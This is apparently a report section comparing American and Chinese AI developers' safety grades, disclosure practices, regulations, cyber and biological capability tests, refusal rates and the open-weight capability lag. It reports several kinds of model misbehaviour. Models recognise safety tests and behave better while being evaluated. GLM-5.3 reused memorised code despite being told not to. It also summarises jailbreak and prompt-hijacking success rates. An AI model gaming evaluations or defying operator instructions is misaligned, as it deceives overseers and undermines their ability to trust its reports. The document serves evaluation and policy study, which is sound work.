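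Eight companies are too few for much confidence in these percentages. Of the 56 possible ways to choose three of the eight, 3 (about one in 19) give an average as low as that of the three Chinese companies, so pure chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. The institute also chose companies mainly for the capability of their models, not at random, which left out Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and other large Chinese developers.

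The size of the national gap also depends heavily on what the experts were grading. The averages below convert their letter grades into numbers.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
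| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap between American and Chinese companies almost disappears in current harms, the domain that depends least on what companies write about themselves. It covers models' scores on safety tests, how well their safeguards resist attack, and harms that journalists and courts have documented. American companies may be better mainly at documenting their safety work, or they may score lower in this domain because they get more scrutiny. The experts marked Meta down partly for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and xAI for sexualised images that its chatbot made of real people, including minors. Similar failures in China might never reach a court or a newspaper. Testing models from both countries under the same conditions is a better way to decide between these explanations.

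### How often Chinese developers publish test results

According to SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, only 3.6 percent of 857 models released by nine Chinese companies came with published safety test results. *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), an article in China Economic Review that draws on a Reuters report, lists the companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. The figure is often quoted and can seem to describe the whole industry, as when Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases came with a published safety report.

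SemiAnalysis looked at model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found 31, or 3.6 percent, with a published safety result that it could match to a specific model. Only nine, or 1.1 percent of all the releases, had results published at or before launch, when they could still have helped people decide whether to use the model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, although the companies may have tested some of those models privately.

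The count is good evidence that Chinese developers have rarely published test results. It includes no American models, so it can't show how far Chinese developers trail American ones. It also averages about 95 releases per company, which suggests that many were minor versions of the same model, and American companies might not publish separate results for such versions either. Anthropic found published results for 3 of the 13 companies, or 23 percent, which is a higher share than for releases.

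A study of 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, allows a partial comparison between China and other countries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Such omissions are common outside China, since only five of the 30 agents were Chinese and at least 20 of the other 25 had no published results. The Chinese agents did look worse on another measure, as only one of the five had a published safety framework or compliance standard of any kind.

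### Changes in China in autumn 2026

Both the Index and the SemiAnalysis count use evidence collected before several Chinese companies changed their practice. Tencent's release of its Hy4 model is the most prominent example. In its launch announcement on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to release the model's weights and system cards within days. The card was 81 pages long and included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company.

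Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). This approach suits open-weight models because teaching a model skills it never learned takes more work than removing its safeguards.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to assess its V4 Pro model. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no right to revise or veto the findings. The resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and whether the model could escape human control, although Thorbecke mentions only the last of these. It concludes that the model's abilities were less dangerous than those of its strongest rivals,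 but that the model was poorly protected against deliberate attempts to get round its safeguards.

These are good terms for a developer-funded assessment. But Concordia AI could only query the model, not examine its internal workings. The assessment also appeared in late November, three months after the model's release if the "0813" in its name is the release date.

DeepSeek has since published rules for managing systemic risk, with stricter requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The Index's finding that DeepSeek has no safety framework is therefore out of date, although the experts might not have given the new framework a high grade.

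Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities, and vetted partners evaluated it for two weeks in the meantime (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Zhipu admitted that it could not control how people altered the model once the weights were public (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A staged release like this gives defenders time to prepare but can't protect those who don't use that time.

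Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but doesn't explain how or by how much. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also reported the reduction in October. Thorbecke adds that Alibaba put new guardrails on its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons for keeping that version closed, since customers have to pay for access to a closed model.

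MiniMax went further with its M4 model. It found that M4 could break some modern encryption schemes and attack the company's own computer systems. Ma reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and offers them separately to a few approved research institutions, all in China. The restrictions should protect foreigners from criminals who download the model, but they would also leave foreign defenders without a tool that Chinese institutions have.

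The evidence for a real change is strongest where a company submitted to outside testing or gave up something customers wanted. But all these examples are recent, and most concern a single model. The next few releases from the same companies will show whether the practice lasts.

### What the law requires

Several American states have turned voluntary safety practices into legal duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws in New York, California and Illinois, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits that Illinois will require. The table lists these state laws beside the European and Chinese rules.

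| Rules | When they apply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits every year from 2028 |
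| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering certain services to the public |

New York's law covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A $1 million fine is small for a company that spends billions on computing power, so the law's effect may depend more on publicity and companies' fear of lawsuits.

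The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent experts assess their models, unless a model is as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find suitable experts after a reasonable effort. The experts should get access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. This is considerably more access than Concordia AI had when it tested V4 Pro.

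The United States has no comparable federal law, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. But the federal government can stop a release. According to the Index, the Commerce Department used export-control powers in June 2026 to order Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model within days of its launch, citing national security.

China's registration system gives its government a more routine way to block a product. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes how the country's AI regulations grew into a formal registry with security assessments. The system is less useful to people in other countries because the 2023 rules apply to services for the public in China and exempt models used only internally or offered only abroad.

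Chinese policy documents show more concern about catastrophe than the registration rules do. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) compares the first two versions of the official AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2024 version warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) also points to growing concern in the 2025 version about misuse of open-source models.

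Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Thorbecke writes that it "explicitly adds loss of control risks", but this concern is at least two years old, since it appears in the earlier versions. The framework is guidance and sets no penalty for developers who ignore it. Chinese regulators issued more specific guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Under these, developers should improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

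Chinese standards allow companies to commission outside assessments but do not require them to. A Chinese standard on AI incidents covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and sorts them into four levels of severity. It does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. It has no obvious category for a model that resists shutdown, though a model that shares hacking techniques would count as a content incident.

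China may soon regulate open-weight models more strictly. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

American and Chinese developers must follow the EU's AI Act if they offer models in the EU, so a company's home country doesn't alone determine which laws apply to it. A strict law at home also doesn't guarantee a good grade. Mistral, which is based in the EU, finished last in the Index, while the top three companies are from the United States, which has no federal AI safety law.

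### Whether Western indexes misread Chinese companies

People in China's AI industry argue that Chinese firms reduce risk in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. The argument has some merit. American companies have mostly regulated themselves, and they publish frameworks to show the public that they are doing so. A Chinese company deals with regulators who can keep its product off the market, so it has less reason to explain itself to the public.

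Outside testing in China can also be hard for foreigners to see. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a research institute with links to the government, invites companies to have their models assessed but publishes most results without naming the models. Western disclosure may also be becoming less public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share information privately under voluntary commitments and new laws.

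The institute tried to allow for this by giving its experts a briefing on Chinese law for each domain. It notes that the grades of Zhipu and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, so in that respect the Index may have been generous to them. The experts were less forgiving about existential safety, describing leaving everything to the government as "complete passivity". Tencent's 81-page card also weakens the cultural argument, since it shows that a Chinese company can publish a Western-style safety report when it wants to.

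Critics also object to giving Chinese companies credit for obeying Chinese rules because of what those rules count as safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as technical reliability. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a company can spend much of its safety effort keeping its chatbot away from forbidden political topics. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from other countries'. Asia Society found that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as regulatory compliance, and that regulators mainly care about information security and content.

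Official statements can be hard to interpret. President Xi's speech at an AI conference in July 2026, for example, included his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. But DigiChina cautions that some official language about safety can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In its view, it is not yet clear that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way that safety researchers elsewhere do.

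Censorship doesn't make a model less likely to help with a biological weapon or to resist shutdown, so passing a content test shouldn't count in a country's favor when comparing catastrophic risk. But a government that already inspects models for political content could add tests for dangerous capabilities without creating a new regulator. Thorbecke points out that a party determined to stay in control has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody controls.

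### Why disclosure is weak evidence of safe conduct

How much can be inferred from a developer not publishing its test results depends on how common publishing is in its country. In an invented example, half the developers in both country A and country B are careful. In A, 80 percent of the careful developers and 40 percent of the careless ones publish their results. In B, only 5 percent of the careful ones and 2 percent of the careless ones do. A developer that doesn't publish therefore has a 75 percent chance of being careless in A, but only about a 51 percent chance in B, barely above the 50 percent share of careless developers overall.

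| | Chance that a developer is careful if it publishes | Chance that it is careful if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 67% | 25% |
| Country B | 71% | 49% |

When a developer publishes no safety results, that is a bad sign if publishing is normal in its country, but it is almost no evidence if nearly every developer there is silent. If China was in the second situation before autumn 2026, the 813 releases without any safety disclosure would reveal little about how careful their makers were. Silence from a Chinese developer will become more worrying if publishing results becomes normal in China.

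Published results can also mislead even when everyone involved is honest, because models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and may behave better than usual. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them almost as often as American models within a few months. Concordia AI often saw V4 Pro notice that it was being tested during shutdown tests, and urged caution in interpreting the results.

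A company with a higher grade for safety practice can still be the larger source of danger, like the leader in Gan's two-country model. Anthropic came first in the Index, but its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software. Mistral, which came last, has much less capable models.

Legal duties make companies' safety disclosures more trustworthy, because a company that lies in a compulsory report risks a penalty. But because careless companies must publish too, publishing becomes weaker evidence that a company is careful. xAI had a published framework, but experts found that nobody in the company had clear authority to act on it. Checking whether staff ran the safety tests, and whether managers ever delayed a release because of them, requires access to a developer's internal records. Illinois will not require such audits until 2028.

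## How models from different countries perform on the same safety tests

Researchers can give models from several countries the same tasks, without relying on what developers publish, to check whether the national gap in companies' safety grades corresponds to a gap in how the models behave. In tests so far, American models have been the most capable of causing harm, while leading Chinese models have refused fewer dangerous requests than American ones. Most of the Chinese models tested are open-weight and most of the American ones are not, so part of the gap may come from openness rather than nationality.

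### Testing ability and refusal separately

A fair comparison gives every model the same tasks, tools and computing budget, and measures capability and refusal separately. Capability tests show whether a model can do something dangerous, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, while refusal tests show whether it declines when asked. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods of testing for misuse: automated questions and tasks, experts who probe a model by hand, and trials that compare people with and without a model's help. Most comparisons between countries use automated tests.

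A model can look safe just because it is weak. Suppose that a weak model refuses 10 percent of dangerous requests and succeeds at 5 percent of those it attempts, while a strong one refuses 90 percent and succeeds at 60 percent. The weak model gives useful help with 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 percent of requests, and the strong one with 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent. The weak model therefore looks slightly safer despite refusing far fewer requests, but it would lose that advantage if its developer made it more capable. If someone removed the safeguards from both, the weak model would give useful help with 5 percent of requests and the strong one with 60 percent.

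The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), changed the filter settings between tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It ran the capability tests on American models without the filters that their developers normally run around them. It turned the filters back on for the refusal tests, so those results reflect the models as the public uses them. In both sets of tests, it left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models themselves.

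### What the leading Chinese models can do

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The table compares some of its scores, in percent, with those of three closed American models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
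| Building attacks on a browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

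GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in mathematics and science, but it was far behind at building attacks. ExploitBench tests this with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far a model progresses from triggering each flaw to taking control of the program. The mathematics scores are so close to 100 that they couldn't reveal a large difference in ability.

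Public tests may also overstate the ability of a model that saw the questions during training. Zhipu ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself.

CAISI combines its results into a single scale by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, which together give

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

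On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If the weaker model succeeds at a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would succeed about 91 percent of the time. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The overall score doesn't show uneven results like those in the table, which is a reason to compare models on hacking alone when assessing cyberattack risk.

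Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the cheapest comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's first study of DeepSeek had found the company's models behind American ones in both cost and performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

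*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released in July 2026. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, scoring 32 percent to GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious result. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI had published a lower score for GLM-5.2, 21.4 percent, a few weeks earlier, so gaps of two or three points between reports don't mean much.

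The two institutes also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

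An attacker needs to succeed only once. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 percent and its attempts are independent, it has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders, so success against it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

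Cost matters for the same reason. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one full-length run on this network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Comparing models at equal computing budgets may therefore understate how useful a cheap model is to criminals, although repeated attempts won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

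GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August, narrowed the gap in capability further. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen similar progress in closed frontier models since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025.

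Irregular also found that memorized code can inflate scores on tests of this kind. It planted flaws in open-source programs and measured whether GLM-5.3 could find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on code memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original program can spot the change without being good at finding new flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem can affect models from any country.

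### Refusals by models of similar ability

GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 are close enough in ability to compare usefully. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2 was also able to do much of the work, so a lack of ability doesn't fully explain the gap.

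CAISI's results are more favourable to GLM-5.2 on requests whose malicious purpose was obvious. The model refused most of the 30 that CAISI wrote. It also resisted public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards, moderately well. The jailbreak that worked best on it often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

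Security professionals also build attacks to find out which flaws they need to fix. A model that refuses all such work protects the public from some criminals but denies defenders a useful tool, so the refusal rate alone can't show which developer struck the better balance. Developers of closed models can avoid part of this conflict by giving vetted defenders more access than the public, but no developer can do this once everyone has the weights.

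Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mainly when the task involved working out how a program operates, but not often enough to interfere with testing.

The starkest figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the method. None of the same methods worked on Claude models with their normal protections. Anthropic knows its own defences and may have prepared them for these methods, so the test probably favoured Claude. It also compared GLM-5.3 without added filters to Claude models with them. Even so, GLM-5.3's failures are consistent with Irregular's tests, in which the model refused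 none of the 13 scenarios.

The Chinese models do badly on some safety tests but not all. In a hijacking attack, an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

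In one of Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory to get the right answer, even though Irregular had told it not to. This is closer to loss of control than to misuse, because the model acted against its operator's instructions. The result isn't evidence of a national difference, though, because Pogorelec gives no results for American models on the same test.

### Biological risks

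Tests of biological risk need particular care because an answer can be detailed but wrong, or correct but harmless. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) separates tests of what a model knows, whether it can help with research tasks, and what it refuses. Its benchmark tests refusal with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. A well-designed model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology and general knowledge about risky subjects. The harmless questions matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

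CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. Weak scientific knowledge doesn't explain this gap, because GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, and their difference on FrontierScience could be due to chance. The result shows that GLM-5.2 had weaker safeguards, but CAISI did not check whether the answers to its sensitive questions were correct, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.2 gave better help.

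Trials with people are the most direct way to measure that help. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial that tested whether language models helped novices with laboratory work relevant to virology. The models produced no statistically significant improvement overall, though there were signs that they helped with individual steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, and many participants in both groups failed to complete the whole task, which made an effect harder to detect. Another trial, from March 2026, compared novices who had access to several frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with people who had only internet search. A trial that gave one group a Chinese model and another an American one would show whether the gap in refusals has practical consequences.

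Until then, how much that gap matters in practice depends partly on how people would use the models. Marshall and colleagues warn that someone could exploit differences in what models refuse. When several models can answer a question equally well, a refusal by one country's model achieves little if another country's model answers it. When only the strongest model has a dangerous ability, protection still depends on that model's safeguards.

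### What Chinese evaluators have found

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is backed by the Chinese state, has run the broadest Chinese tests that include Western models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and AI research without human control. The laboratory sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. It put none in the red zone, and all were green for cyberattacks. These results are reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but are weak evidence about those of 2026, because the earlier models were safe partly because they were less capable. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in February and examined five areas in more detail, including cyberattacks, manipulation and deception.

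Also in February, the laboratory published tools that run more than 20 safety benchmarks on Chinese and Western models. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used them in *DeepSight* and found that no model was safest against every severe risk. Some models that ranked high overall failed badly on a particular risk, and some that ranked low overall came first on one. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking ranked last on manipulation, although CAISI had rated it in November 2025 as the most capable Chinese model yet.

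Zhang and colleagues also tested how models handle requests that combine text and pictures. Every group of models was less safe than with text alone, and closed models' advantage over open ones grew. Some requests look harmless unless the picture and words are considered together, and models that reason before answering caught more of them.

Other Chinese evaluators add less to the comparison. CAICT's results are mostly anonymous, but Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro matches the Western test results on the model's abilities and safeguards.

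### Nationality or openness

In most of the 2026 tests, the American models were closed and the Chinese ones open, so it is hard to tell whether nationality or openness explains the gap. An older comparison helps because it includes Llama 4, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and Grok 4, a closed model from xAI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected the scores from Stanford University's HELM project, which runs many models through the same tests. The maximum score is 1, and higher scores mean safer responses to harmful requests. The last column covers the group of risks that includes cyberattacks.

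| Model | Country | Weights | Overall | System and operational risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | Closed | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | Closed | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | China | Open | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | Closed | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | Open | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | Open | 0.55 | 0.29 |
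| DeepSeek R1 | China | Open | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | United States | Closed | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Among the open models, Alibaba's did better than Meta's, which did better than the other two Chinese models. Not all Chinese or open-weight models scored low, and a closed American model had the worst overall result.

Nationality accounted for 43 percent of the variation in safety grades among the eight companies behind these models. It accounted for only 12 percent of the variation in the models' overall test scores, and 28 percent in their scores for system and operational risks. American companies therefore had a larger lead in their grades than in their models' responses, though their models' lead was larger for the more dangerous kinds of request than for harmful requests in general. All of these models date from 2025, and eight are too few for precise estimates.

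A second set of HELM results, also collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025), shows a similar pattern for the six companies whose models have scores. On HarmBench, a demanding test of how models respond to harmful requests, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.47, between Grok 4 at 0.40 and Llama 4 at 0.66. GPT-5 scored 0.98. The averages over all five tests range only from 0.84 to 0.98 because they include easier tests and one of social bias, so they hide most of the difference in how the models respond to dangerous requests.

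Researchers could better separate the two explanations by testing open and closed models of similar ability from each country. They would test each model first without any surrounding filters and then in the form its developer offers. If the Chinese models still refused fewer requests without filters, the cause would be how their developers train them. If the gap disappeared without filters, it would come mainly from the protections that closed services add.

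Even then, openness would be part of national practice, because it is a choice about how to release a model. If American companies released their strongest models openly and Chinese companies kept theirs closed, the gap might be reversed. This matters for policy because a rule about releasing weights would apply to open models from any country, while restrictions on Chinese companies would not cover open American models.

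Open releases can also influence how other developers judge risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the danger from one open-weight model's knowledge of chemistry as limited, partly because other open-weight models already have comparable knowledge. This is reasonable for a single release, since releasing knowledge that is already freely available adds little danger. But if every developer reasons this way, each permissive release makes the next one easier to justify, including in other countries.

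### How far to trust the results

Several evaluators have an interest in the results. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls against Chinese companies. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and Shanghai AI Laboratory depends on the Chinese state. Results are more credible when they go against the evaluator's interest, as with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. They are also more credible when evaluators in different countries agree. The British and American institutes both placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, although in the British institute's test on the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5.

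To reduce the chance of an unfair set-up, CAISI also used the settings that Zhipu recommends and reproduced two of the company's published results. UK AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Language is harder to allow for. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 mentions no tests in Chinese, and a developer may train a model to refuse more reliably in the language most of its customers use. English tests could then understate how reliably a Chinese model refuses requests in Chinese and overstate how reliably an American model does. Running each set of questions in both languages would show how large the effect is.

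Models that detect tests can distort a comparison even if evaluators treat them identically. Suppose two models would each help with 20 percent of dangerous requests in ordinary use, but refuse whenever they detect a test. If one detects 10 percent of tests and the other 60 percent, their measured rates would be 18 and 8 percent. The second would look less than half as dangerous, although both behave the same way in ordinary use. Chinese models now detect tests almost as often as American ones, which should reduce this distortion between countries but makes both countries' results less trustworthy.

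A model and the service built around it can behave differently. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers instead of using Zhipu's or DeepSeek's online services, so any filters those companies run for their customers did not affect the results. This is the right way to measure what criminals could get from an open model, because they can also run it themselves, but it would be an unfair way to compare two chatbots. For a closed model, testing with filters is a better guide to public misuse, while testing without them shows what could happen if someone stole the weights or the developer's staff misused the model.

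## How fast AI capabilities spread from one country to another

A safeguard on one company's model protects people only until somebody offers an equally capable model without it. Most recent estimates put the strongest open-weight models, which mostly come from China, between four and ten months behind the leading closed American models. Researchers know less about how capabilities spread, because some of the possible channels are secret or illegal.

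### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure the lag by finding the date when a leading model first performed as well as the follower's best model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones instead, and found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January.

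That four-month lag came with a gap of 8 points on the index. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points would normally take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A new leading model widens the gap in points on the day it comes out, but the lag in months is still measured from when the leader reached the follower's current level.

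The UK AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking ability only, by comparing the release dates of models that performed equally well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on a simulated company network. The institute therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

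Lyptus Research measured AI models' hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can finish. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports that open models trailed the best models by 5.7 months on this measure. The task length the best models can handle has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which suggests that open models could handle tasks about half as long.

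| Measure | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since 2023 | Chinese behind American | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | Open behind closed | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | Open behind closed | 4 to 6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | Open behind closed | 8 to 10 |
| British government hacking tests, July 2026 | Open behind closed | 4 to 7 |
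| Epoch's hacking index, October 2026 | Open behind closed | 6 to 7 |
| Length of hacking task | Open behind closed | 5.7 |

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used about 110 scores. Developers can practise on public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle new problems. Developers also choose which results to publish. In Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But Kimi K3 trailed Opus 4.8 at building attacks, even in results that Zhipu published.

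The lag also varies by skill. Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a score of 84.5 percent for the model on CyberGym, a test that involves known security flaws, slightly above the 83.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, where models have to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks in six hours and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

Release-date comparisons also measure the follower's lag when it is smallest. A model that is four months behind when it comes out is six months behind two months later, unless a better one has replaced it. Some models that anyone may download are also far too large to run on a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes of memory even in a compressed format. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. That longer lag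 matters for a lone attacker without the money or skill to rent servers.

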